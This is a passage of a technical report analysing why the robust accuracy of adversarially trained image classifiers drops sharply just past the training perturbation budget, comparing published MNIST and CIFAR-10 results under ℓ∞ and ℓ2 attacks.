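# Why adversarially trained robust accuracy drops sharply just past the training perturbation budget

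## Robust accuracy, the training budget and the distance to the decision boundary

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Small, deliberately chosen changes to those values, called adversarial perturbations, can make an otherwise accurate network return the wrong label, often when a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed pictures instead of the originals. For each picture, the training procedure looks for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, called the training budget.

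An adversarially trained network often keeps most of its accuracy against perturbations up to the training budget and loses it at slightly larger ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the source of the usual training method, reported this for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. The paper reported no such drop for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

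### Norms, attacks and the training objective

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, and its size can be measured with different norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can change every pixel by the full limit, whereas under an ℓ2 limit, changing more pixels leaves less room to change each one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing a single pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of size 0.3 in both norms, while changing every pixel by 0.3 gives one of size 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 8.4 in ℓ2 (own calculation).

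The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation an attacker may make. The training budget limits the perturbed examples that a network learns from, and the test budget limits the attack on the finished network. The two can differ, and the drop appears only when the test budget exceeds the training budget. For CIFAR-10, papers state ε in units of 1/255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

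Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the network, x for an image and y for its correct label. D is the distribution of such pairs, and E is the average over it. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed δ that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst loss low.

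For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at a reasonable cost, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects itself along the way:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, both from a random starting point. The trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds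 for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

In the training objective, ε only sets the maximum size of the perturbations that the inner search considers. With ε = 0.3, a perturbation of size 0.31 contributes nothing to the loss, however badly the network handles it.

### From margins to the robustness curve

The margin of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on it, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it using the scores, or logits, that a network assigns to the classes. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive where the classifier is right and zero on the decision boundary, so the margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest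 point where the logit margin is zero. Multiplying every score by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but leaves the margin unchanged, because the boundary does not move.

A two-class linear classifier decides by the sign of the score w·x + b. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the margin of a correctly classified input, meaning its distance to the decision boundary, as |w·x + b| divided by ‖w‖₂ for the ℓ2 norm, and by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, for the ℓ∞ norm. The numerator is how far the score must move to reach the boundary, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can move it. Deep networks have no such closed form, but the same two quantities determine their margins.

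Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of size up to ε. An input passes that test exactly when its shortest successful perturbation is longer than ε. Hence, with d for the margin,

ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with d > ε

which is how Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness curve, the plot of robust accuracy against the test budget. At ε = 0 the curve gives clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets right. From there it can only fall or stay level. Between any two budgets it falls by the share of inputs whose margins lie between them. With many inputs the small steps merge into a smooth line, and its downward slope at ε is the density of margins at ε:

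−dρ/dε = p(ε)

Two older measures of robustness each summarize this distribution in a single number, which is not enough to show a sharp drop in robust accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) used the average size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, which is the area under the robustness curve. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) used, among other measures, the fraction of inputs that fail at a given ε, which is one minus the height of the curve at that ε. Both correspondences leave aside how the measures treat inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation.

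The shape of the robust accuracy curve can depend on the norm as well as on the network and the dataset. For linear classifiers, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. Göpfert and colleagues showed that this does not hold for all classifiers, using an example where the decision boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at ℓ2 distance exactly 1 from it. In the ℓ2 norm, robust accuracy drops from one to zero at a budget of 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same points lie at various distances from the parabola, so robust accuracy falls in steps.

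### A worked example with ten inputs

Suppose three networks, each trained with a budget of 0.30 on the MNIST scale, are tested on the same ten inputs, with invented margins. Network A's margins are spread out. Network B matches A except that inputs 3 to 6, whose margins in A are below the training budget, have margins just above it. Network C matches B except that the margins of inputs 8 to 10 shrink to 0.33.

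| Input | Margin, A | Margin, B | Margin, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Counting the margins above each test budget gives the three robustness curves.

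| Test budget ε | Robust accuracy, A | Robust accuracy, B | Robust accuracy, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.34 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Between ε = 0.30 and 0.34, network A loses 10 points of robust accuracy and network B loses 50. Yet B is nowhere worse than A, since every margin in B is at least as large as in A and their curves coincide from 0.34 onwards. B drops more steeply because the accuracy it gained over A inside the training budget disappears by 0.34. Network C has a larger drop, and part of it is a real loss, because inputs that used to withstand 0.35 no longer do. Both B and C show a steep drop, so telling these cases apart requires a second curve from a network with different training. Testing only at ε = 0.30 would miss C's loss because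 B and C score the same there. The average margin would miss it too, since C's is larger than A's (0.263 against 0.239).

The collapse in B's accuracy past 0.30 and the concentration of its margins there are the same fact, since the second table is only a count of the first. To explain the collapse, we have to find what in the training loss, the network or the data puts the margins there. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) saw the slope of the accuracy curve change near the training budget on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They suggested that a training procedure may shift decision boundaries "so that data points lie just beyond this threshold". The curve already shows that the data points lie there, but it is weak evidence that training caused this. They themselves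 wrote only that the change in slope could be a sign of overfitting to the budget.

Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel of an MNIST image by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so it misclassifies the attacked images from every other class. This limits robust accuracy to about 10 percent once the budget passes 0.5, and a network with 89 percent at ε = 0.3 must therefore lose nearly 80 percentage points over the next 0.2 (own calculation). This much of the steepness comes from the pixel scale, however the network was trained. On CIFAR-10, turning an image grey takes about sixteen times the usual training budget of 8/255, so the same limit can't explain the drop near that budget. It also doesn't explain why MNIST networks fail soon after 0.3 instead of gradually up to 0.5.

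### Attacks give upper bounds on margins

The identity between the robust accuracy curve and the margins holds for true margins, which researchers rarely know. If an attack finds a successful perturbation of size 0.32, the margin is at most 0.32. But a failed attack does not give a lower bound on the margin, since a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than true robust accuracy at every perturbation size.

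Weaker attacks overestimate robust accuracy by more. Against one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6 percent robust accuracy with FGSM, 93.2 percent with 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3 percent with 100 steps of PGD and 20 random restarts. FGSM therefore overestimated the network's robust accuracy by more than six percentage points.

Formal verification can prove that no successful perturbation of a given input exists within a budget. The exact problem is NP-hard, so verification tools either approximate the answer or require much more computation (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used exact verification on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They took ten MNIST images and, for each of the nine wrong labels, compared the smallest ℓ∞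 perturbation that a strong iterative attack could find with the provably smallest one. On the adversarially trained version of the network, their verifier finished 81 of the 90 cases. The smallest perturbations found by the attack averaged 0.211, compared with 0.193 for the true minimum.

That average suggests that iterative attacks work well, but in many cases across the experiments the true distance was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the distance the attack found. These overestimates were also clustered. For an image of the digit 9, the attack overestimated the distance for one target label after another, because the gradient initially led away from the nearest misclassified input. Such uneven errors can change the shape of a measured curve as well as its height.

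This kind of check is still infeasible for networks of practical size, so evaluators run many attacks instead. *AttackBench* (2024) records the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in a large collection has found for each test input, and draws the curve from those distances. Scionis and colleagues use the same construction to judge AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the public RobustBench ranking. They rebuilt AutoAttack's ℓ∞ curves for 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and found that the area above each curve was between 98.3 and 99.7 percent of the area produced by their whole collection of attacks. This close agreement makes a gross error in recent curves less likely, but every attack in the collection follows gradients, so all of them could miss the same perturbations. Scionis and colleagues also observe that benchmarks still report robust accuracy at a single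 ε. Such a ranking does not show what happens past the training budget.

Even a modest overestimate of margins matters here, because the margins behind the sharp drop lie so close to the training budget. Suppose an attack overstates margins by 11.6 percent, the average gap per case that Carlini and colleagues report for the adversarially trained network. An input with a true margin of 0.28 would then have a measured margin of 0.312, above a training budget of 0.30 (own calculation). Part of a drop that seems to begin just past the budget may therefore begin just before it.

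## How sharp the drop is on different datasets and norms

Mądry and colleagues attacked their two trained networks with PGD at a range of test budgets in both norms and plotted the results. They reported the sharp drop on MNIST from this plot. The caption includes no accuracy figures for either network.

Ding and colleagues report those figures in the appendix to their paper on MMA training, which sets a separate perturbation size for each image. For comparison, they also trained networks with fixed budgets, and they tested all of them at several budgets. They used small networks with two convolutional layers for MNIST and 28-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10.

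Ding and colleagues used an attack protocol that was heavy for its time. They ran PGD 50 times on each MNIST image, from random starting points and with 100 steps per run, and 10 times on each CIFAR-10 image. Half of the runs raised the cross-entropy loss, and the other half directly reduced the logit margin. These were white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack. They also ran transfer attacks, testing each network on the perturbations that the same procedure had found against all the other networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, this came to 900 attacks per image on MNIST and 320 on CIFAR-10 at every test budget. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed.

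### The cliff on MNIST

The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that each network still classified correctly under all the attacks. The last row shows results for the network that Mądry and colleagues released, under the same attacks.

| Training budget (ℓ∞) | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 99.21 | 73.58 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 99.40 | 96.35 | 48.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
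| 0.2 | 99.22 | 97.44 | 92.12 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 98.96 | 97.90 | 96.00 | 91.76 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 96.64 | 94.69 | 91.57 | 86.49 | 77.47 |
| 0.3 (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.53 | 97.08 | 94.83 | 89.64 | 0.11 |

The network trained at 0.3 loses 7 points of accuracy as the perturbation grows from 0 to 0.3, and another 91.5 points between 0.3 and 0.4 (own calculation). The network trained at 0.2 loses 7 points up to 0.2 and 91.3 points between 0.2 and 0.3. The drop moves with the training budget, which is good evidence that the budget determines where it happens. The released network's results agree closely with those of the network that Ding and colleagues trained themselves, so a single unusual training run can't explain the pattern.

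The drop is more gradual for the MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.1. Nearly half of the images still withstand attacks at 0.2, twice the training budget, and the rest fail by 0.3, so the drop takes two steps of the table instead of one. It is fair to say that robust accuracy collapses just past the training budget for the networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3, but an exaggeration for the one trained at 0.1.

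The test budgets are also 0.1 apart, so a network that collapsed completely at 0.31 would have the same entries in this table as one that declined evenly up to 0.4. From these entries we can calculate only an average loss of about 9 points for every 0.01 of extra budget between 0.3 and 0.4. The claim that most of the loss comes early in that interval rests on the plot by Mądry and colleagues.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, called the poor accuracy past 0.3 expected, since the network never trained on larger perturbations. That is a reason not to count on any accuracy past 0.3, but it doesn't explain why nearly every image fails within the next 0.1. The CIFAR-10 results below show that a network can face perturbations larger than its training budget without such a sharp drop in accuracy.

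Sharma and Chen also tried to move the limit by retraining the same network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, but training failed from 0.4 upwards. Most of the failed networks scored 11.35 percent on both clean and attacked images. That is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so they evidently labeled every image "1". Ding and colleagues got a usable network at 0.4, with clean accuracy two to three points lower, but at 0.45 they also got 11.35 percent. Other training schedules reach 79 to 87 percent at a test budget of 0.4. The table stops at 0.4, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' usable network drops sharply past its training budget.

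The sharp drop can make an ensemble far less robust than one of its members. Ding and colleagues combined MNIST networks trained at different budgets into an ensemble that decides by majority vote. At a test budget of 0.3, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 3.37 percent, while the network trained at 0.3 scores 91.76 percent alone. They attribute this gap to the sharp drop, because networks trained at smaller budgets already fail at 0.3 and outvote the ones that still work. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding ensemble scored 46.95 percent at 8/255, about the same as the single network trained at that budget.

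The drop is steep even without adversarial training. The standard network in the first row was trained without perturbed images, yet its accuracy falls from 73.58 percent at a perturbation size of 0.1 to 2.31 percent at 0.2, a loss of 71 points in one step. Most MNIST images thus have similar ℓ∞ margins even in an ordinary network. Adversarial training at 0.2 or 0.3 makes the largest one-step drop about 20 points bigger and, more strikingly, moves it to just past the training budget, where it starts from above 90 percent accuracy.

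### A steady slope on CIFAR-10

Here are the corresponding results for CIFAR-10, with all budgets in units of 1/255.

| Training budget (ℓ∞) | ε = 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 90.44 | 66.31 | 33.49 | 12.22 | 3.01 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 4.69 |
| 12 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 | 9.48 |
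| 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 13.37 |
| 20 | 61.06 | 51.72 | 43.13 | 33.73 | 24.55 | 15.66 |
| 8 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 68.01 | 44.68 | 25.03 | 12.15 | 5.18 |

The network trained at 8/255 loses accuracy sharply even within its training budget. As the test budget grows, accuracy falls by 17.4, 21.3, 19.8, 14.3 and 7.6 points in successive steps (own calculation). The largest drop, 21.3 points, comes between 4/255 and 8/255, and the step just past the training budget is slightly smaller, at 19.8 points. At 8/255, the network has lost almost half of its original accuracy.

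Unlike on MNIST, the steepest part of the curve also does not follow the training budget. For the networks trained at 12, 16 and 20, it lies between 8 and 12, although at 20 the first five steps are all nearly equal. Only the network trained at 4 has its steepest step right after its budget, losing 32.8 points there compared with 24.1 in the step before. This bend is mild and could equally be the ordinary middle part of an S-shaped curve. A fivefold increase in the training budget moves the steepest step by one column at most, and mainly lowers the left end of the curve and raises the right end.

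In the first row, a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls from 94.92 percent to zero within 4/255, the largest single-step loss in either table, even though the cliff is usually associated with MNIST. Ordinary networks therefore have a steep curve on both datasets. Adversarial training at 0.2 or 0.3 on MNIST moves the drop to larger budgets and leaves it almost as steep, whereas on CIFAR-10 adversarial training spreads the loss over a wide range of budgets. An explanation of the MNIST cliff therefore has to account for why the margins of different examples stay similar in size as adversarial training enlarges them.

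Later papers have sometimes cited the drop as if it were general. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, write that Mądry and colleagues show that "the robust error sharply increases" when the training budget is below the test budget. They don't say which figure shows this. The matching passage is the caption of the plot described above, which reports the sharp drop only for MNIST.

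Their sentence concerns training budgets that are too small for a given attack, so the fair test is to compare training budgets at a fixed test budget, which means reading down a column of the tables. On MNIST at a test budget of 0.3, training at 0.2 instead of 0.3 lowers robust accuracy by 90.9 points. On CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 12/255, the same proportional reduction, from 12/255 to 8/255, lowers it by 5.5 points (own calculation). Training below the test budget hurts on both datasets, but "sharply" is accurate only for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the best training budget may not equal the test budget, since the network trained at 12/255 does slightly better against attacks of 8/255 than the one trained at 8/255.

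### The ℓ2 norm removes most of the difference

Ding and colleagues repeated the exercise with networks trained and tested in the ℓ2 norm. On MNIST the results were as follows.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | ε = 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 99.21 | 86.61 | 22.78 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 99.30 | 95.06 | 46.84 | 2.71 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | 98.76 | 94.82 | 72.70 | 14.20 | 0.21 |
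| 3.0 | 97.14 | 90.01 | 71.03 | 38.93 | 4.71 |
| 4.0 | 93.41 | 82.34 | 66.25 | 43.44 | 12.18 |

These curves fall quickly, but the fall starts before the test budget reaches the training budget. The network trained at 2.0 has lost 26 points by a test budget of 2.0, and the one trained at 3.0 has lost 58 points by 3.0. The standard network has the largest drop between neighboring test budgets in the table, losing 64 points between 1.0 and 2.0. Adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm therefore makes the largest drop on MNIST smaller, while training at 0.2 or 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm makes it larger.

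On CIFAR-10, the choice of norm hardly affects the drop. The network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 has accuracies of 83.25, 66.69, 46.08, 26.05, 11.92 and 4.21 percent at test budgets from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Each is within two percentage points of the corresponding accuracy for the network trained at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

The four settings can be compared directly because, in each, the three smallest training budgets equal one, two and three steps of the test grid. This makes it possible to divide the accuracy lost in the step just past the training budget by the accuracy lost in the step just before it. A ratio of 1 means that accuracy falls equally in both steps, and a large ratio means that it falls much more in the step past the budget. All ratios were calculated for this report from the results of Ding and colleagues.

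| Training budget, in steps of the test grid | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (0.1; 1.0; 4/255; 0.5) | 15.7 | 11.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two (0.2; 2.0; 8/255; 1.0) | 17.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Three (0.3; 3.0; 12/255; 1.5) | 21.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Of the four combinations of dataset and norm, only MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm has a cliff at every training budget, and the bend there gets sharper as the budget grows. In the ℓ2 norm, the MNIST bend is strong at the smallest budget, 1.0, and almost gone at the largest. Some of the bend at 1.0 would be there without adversarial training, because the standard network has a ratio of 5.1 at the same point. On CIFAR-10, no ratio is far from 1 in either norm.

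The ℓ2 results can be checked against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ding and colleagues also ran on the first 1,000 test images for these networks. This attack looks for the shortest perturbation that succeeds rather than working within a fixed budget, so each result estimates a margin. For the MNIST network trained at 2.0, a quarter of the estimated margins were below 1.85, half were below 2.43 and three quarters were below 2.82. The estimated margins were therefore spread out rather than bunched just past 2.0.

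The spread of the estimated margins grows with the training budget. The interquartile range is 0.76 for the standard MNIST network, 0.97 after training at 2.0, 1.60 at 3.0 and 2.37 at 4.0 (own calculation). The relative increase is larger on CIFAR-10, where the quartiles are 0.05 and 0.13 for the standard network, and 0.30 and 1.62 after training at 1.0. The two kinds of attack also give consistent results at individual perturbation sizes. For the MNIST network trained at 1.0, the median estimated margin is 1.95, and the network still classifies 47 percent of images correctly under the combined PGD attacks at 2.0. Ding and colleagues did not run the Carlini-Wagner attack on their ℓ∞-trained networks, so this comparison is unavailable for the sharp ℓ∞ drop on MNIST.

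### Whether weak attacks could produce the cliff

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and it may be misleading here because the networks were both trained and tested with PGD. A network could in principle learn to defeat PGD within the training budget of 0.3 without becoming robust, for instance by making its gradients uninformative inside that range. PGD would then fail up to 0.3 and succeed beyond it, so the curve would show a sharp drop that the true margins would not produce.

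The network trained at 0.3 has a measured robust accuracy of 0.22 percent at 0.4, and better attacks could only lower that figure. The sharp drop could therefore be an artefact only if the true accuracy at 0.3 and below were much lower than measured.

The transfer attacks test for this because they don't rely on the gradients of the network under attack. With white-box attacks alone, the network trained at 0.3 had an accuracy of 91.86 percent at 0.3 and 2.03 percent at 0.4. Adding 850 transfer attacks lowered these to 91.76 and 0.22 percent, which made the drop slightly larger. For the released network of Mądry and colleagues, the transfer attacks lowered accuracy at 0.3 by only 0.15 percentage points.

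Mądry and colleagues had looked for hidden weaknesses in two other ways. For five images from each dataset, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers that a few restarts would have missed. They also attacked the MNIST network with perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, which left its accuracy at 95.7 percent, compared with 89.3 percent under direct attack. If the network's own gradients had been uninformative, the transferred perturbations should have lowered accuracy more than the direct ones.

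The MNIST network trained at 0.4 does worse on the same test than the one trained at 0.3, so the flat part of its curve is less reliable. Its accuracy against perturbations of size 0.4 is 85.02 percent under white-box attacks, and the transfer attacks lower that to 77.47 percent. For about one image in thirteen, 50 runs of PGD on the network itself missed a perturbation that succeeds.

Exact verification would show whether the cliff is real, but Carlini and colleagues managed it only for ten images on a much smaller network. If attacks overestimated every margin by the same percentage, there would still be a cliff, but at a smaller budget. For a gradual decline to look like a cliff, the attacks would have to overestimate small margins by a lot and larger ones by little, so that the measured margins all ended up just past 0.3. The transfer results make that unlikely for most of the images,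 though all of these attacks used gradients from some network and could miss the same adversarial examples.

Weak attacks have distorted at least one published curve. Mądry and colleagues reported that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" against ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5. Sharma and Chen attacked the same network with perturbations computed on undefended networks. One attack, which favours large changes to a few pixels, succeeded on 94.5 percent of 1,000 test images with perturbations of average ℓ2 length 4.19. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 71.3 percent with an average length of 3.70. The averages don't show how many perturbations were longer than 4.5, but these success rates are hard to reconcile with good accuracy at that size. PGD had probably missed many successful perturbations, so the ℓ2 curve that Mądry and colleagues plotted for MNIST is a poor guide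 to the network's true accuracy. The ℓ2 tables above come from networks trained in that norm, and their results agree with those of a second attack.

In *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) also found a roughly linear decline for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of their networks trained on random noise fell linearly up to 5/255 and more slowly after that. They measured all these accuracies with only 20 steps of PGD. At 8/255, using 100 steps instead lowered the accuracy of their best noise-trained network from 55.5 to 51.9 percent, but lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network only from 45.8 to 45.05 percent. The slower decline of the noise-trained networks past 5/255 may therefore be partly due to an attack that stopped too early. The linear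 decline of the adversarially trained networks is more reliable, and it matches the results Ding and colleagues got with much heavier attacks.

### Other datasets and later networks

Risse and colleagues saw the change in slope on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which extends the pattern to a second dataset. However, they combined adversarial training with a regularizer that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, so the change can't be credited to adversarial training alone. The budget was 0.1 on both datasets. The same figure includes curves for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, and for a set of German traffic signs, with 4/255, but Risse and colleagues noted a change in slope only for the two greyscale datasets.

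All the fixed-budget results in the tables come from networks of 2017 and 2018, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved greatly since then. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) put it above 70 percent at 8/255 for networks trained with additional data, compared with 46 percent for the network in the table above. A network with 70 percent robust accuracy at its training budget has lost at most 30 points by then, so it has more left to lose past the budget and could lose it faster.

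The older data offer slight evidence of this. Ding and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes a network for changing its prediction when an image is perturbed. At 8/255, approximately its training budget, it scored 52.92 percent, the best result of any single network in their comparison. It lost 18.0 points in the step before 8/255 and 19.9 points in the step after, a ratio of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for the plain network (own calculation). This is only one network and the difference is small, but the direction is consistent with better training building up a plateau.

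Hagai and Weiss tested 69 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. All the networks had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Almost all did worse than a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image, and one example fell below 5 percent accuracy. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 also allows much larger changes concentrated on a few pixels, although Hagai and Weiss describe these perturbations as only slightly different from those used in training. The budget is demanding even for networks trained in the ℓ2 norm: the one Ding and colleagues trained at 1.0 has 26 percent robust accuracy at 1.5 and 12 percent at 2.0. A single low score at 1.74 is therefore as consistent with a steady decline as with a sharp drop.

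The curves that Scionis and colleagues rebuilt in 2026 for 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models are the right kind of data for this question. But their published comparison uses the total area above each curve, and a curve with a bend at 8/255 can have the same area as one without. Neither that comparison nor the older tables can settle whether the curves of the leading 2025 and 2026 networks have begun to bend at their training budgets.

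## What the training loss rewards and where the margins end up

On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, a network trained with a budget ε of 0.2 or 0.3 has most of its margins between ε and ε + 0.1. The training loss covers only perturbations up to ε, but that alone doesn't explain why the margins cluster just above ε. Training with the same loss can also push the decision boundary much further out, and on CIFAR-10 it leaves many margins near zero and others well above ε.

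### One training step on an image that is already robust

Take an image that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. Let m be its worst-case logit margin, the one at the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. It is positive, because no allowed perturbation changes the label. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at that point and its gradient with respect to the weights are

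L = log(1 + e^(−m))

∇L = −[1 / (1 + e^m)] · ∇m

The step therefore pushes m up with a weight of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. An image with m = 5 influences the step about 75 times less than an image on the decision boundary, if ∇m is equally large for both (own calculation).

For more than two classes, Ding and colleagues show that the weight is one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. With ten classes and m = 5, the weight lies between 0.007 and 0.057, depending on how high the other wrong classes score (own calculation). It still shrinks exponentially as m grows.

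The weight never reaches zero, so the loss always favours a larger m. But a larger m need not mean a larger margin, since rescaling the scores changes only m. To a first approximation, the distance from the edge of the training budget to the boundary is

d − ε ≈ m / g

where d is the margin and g is the rate at which the logit margin falls as the perturbation grows past ε. Suppose ε = 0.3 and m = 5. If the logit margin falls at a rate of 25 per unit of pixel value, the boundary is at 0.5. If it falls at a rate of 500, the boundary is at 0.31 (own calculation). The two networks have the same training loss on this image, yet one of them fails just past the training budget.

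### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, with class 0 at x = 0 and class 1 at x = 1, and the training budget is 0.3. The attacker can move the class 0 input up as far as 0.3 and the class 1 input down as far as 0.7, so every boundary between 0.3 and 0.7 gives zero robust error at the training budget. A boundary at 0.5 gives both classes a margin of 0.5, but a boundary at 0.31 gives class 0 a margin of only 0.31.

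A linear logistic model computes the score wx + c and has its boundary at t = −c/w. Its worst-case logit margins are w(t − 0.3) for class 0 and w(0.7 − t) for class 1, so the training loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−w(t − 0.3))) + log(1 + e^(−w(0.7 − t)))

For any positive w, this loss is smallest at t = 0.5. Moving the boundary towards 0.3 raises the class 0 term by more than it lowers the class 1 term. Gradient descent therefore takes the model to 0.5, even though every boundary from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same robust error. In this example, ordinary training on the unperturbed inputs also puts the boundary at 0.5.

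So a loss that only covers perturbations up to ε allows a boundary just outside the training budget but does not require one. Whether training moves the boundary to the middle also depends on how steep the score is. Suppose the model has reached w = 100 with its boundary at 0.35. Its loss is then 0.0067, half the loss of a model with w = 25 and its boundary exactly in the middle. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would move the boundary only to 0.39 in 100,000 steps and would need close to a billion to reach 0.49 (own calculation). Ding and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 100,000 steps, although with a different optimizer. A steep model can therefore keep an off-centre boundary for a whole training run because its gradients are tiny.

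### When a training step enlarges the margin

Theorem 3.1 in Ding and colleagues' paper gives exact conditions for a single image. Write r(k) for the size of the smallest perturbation that lowers the logit margin to k or below. The margin d is then r(0). Let m₀ be the worst-case logit margin within ε before a training step, and suppose the step raises that worst-case value. Then

r_after(m₀) ≥ r_before(m₀)

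An attacker now needs at least as large a perturbation as before to push the logit margin down to its old worst value. If a smaller one were enough, it would lie within ε, and the worst case would not have improved.

What this implies for the margin depends on how ε compares with the margin before the step.

| Before the step | Old worst-case logit margin m₀ | What the step increases |
|---|---|---|
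| ε equals the margin | zero | the margin itself |
| ε is smaller than the margin | zero or positive | a lower bound on the margin |
| ε is larger than the margin | zero or negative | an upper bound on the margin |

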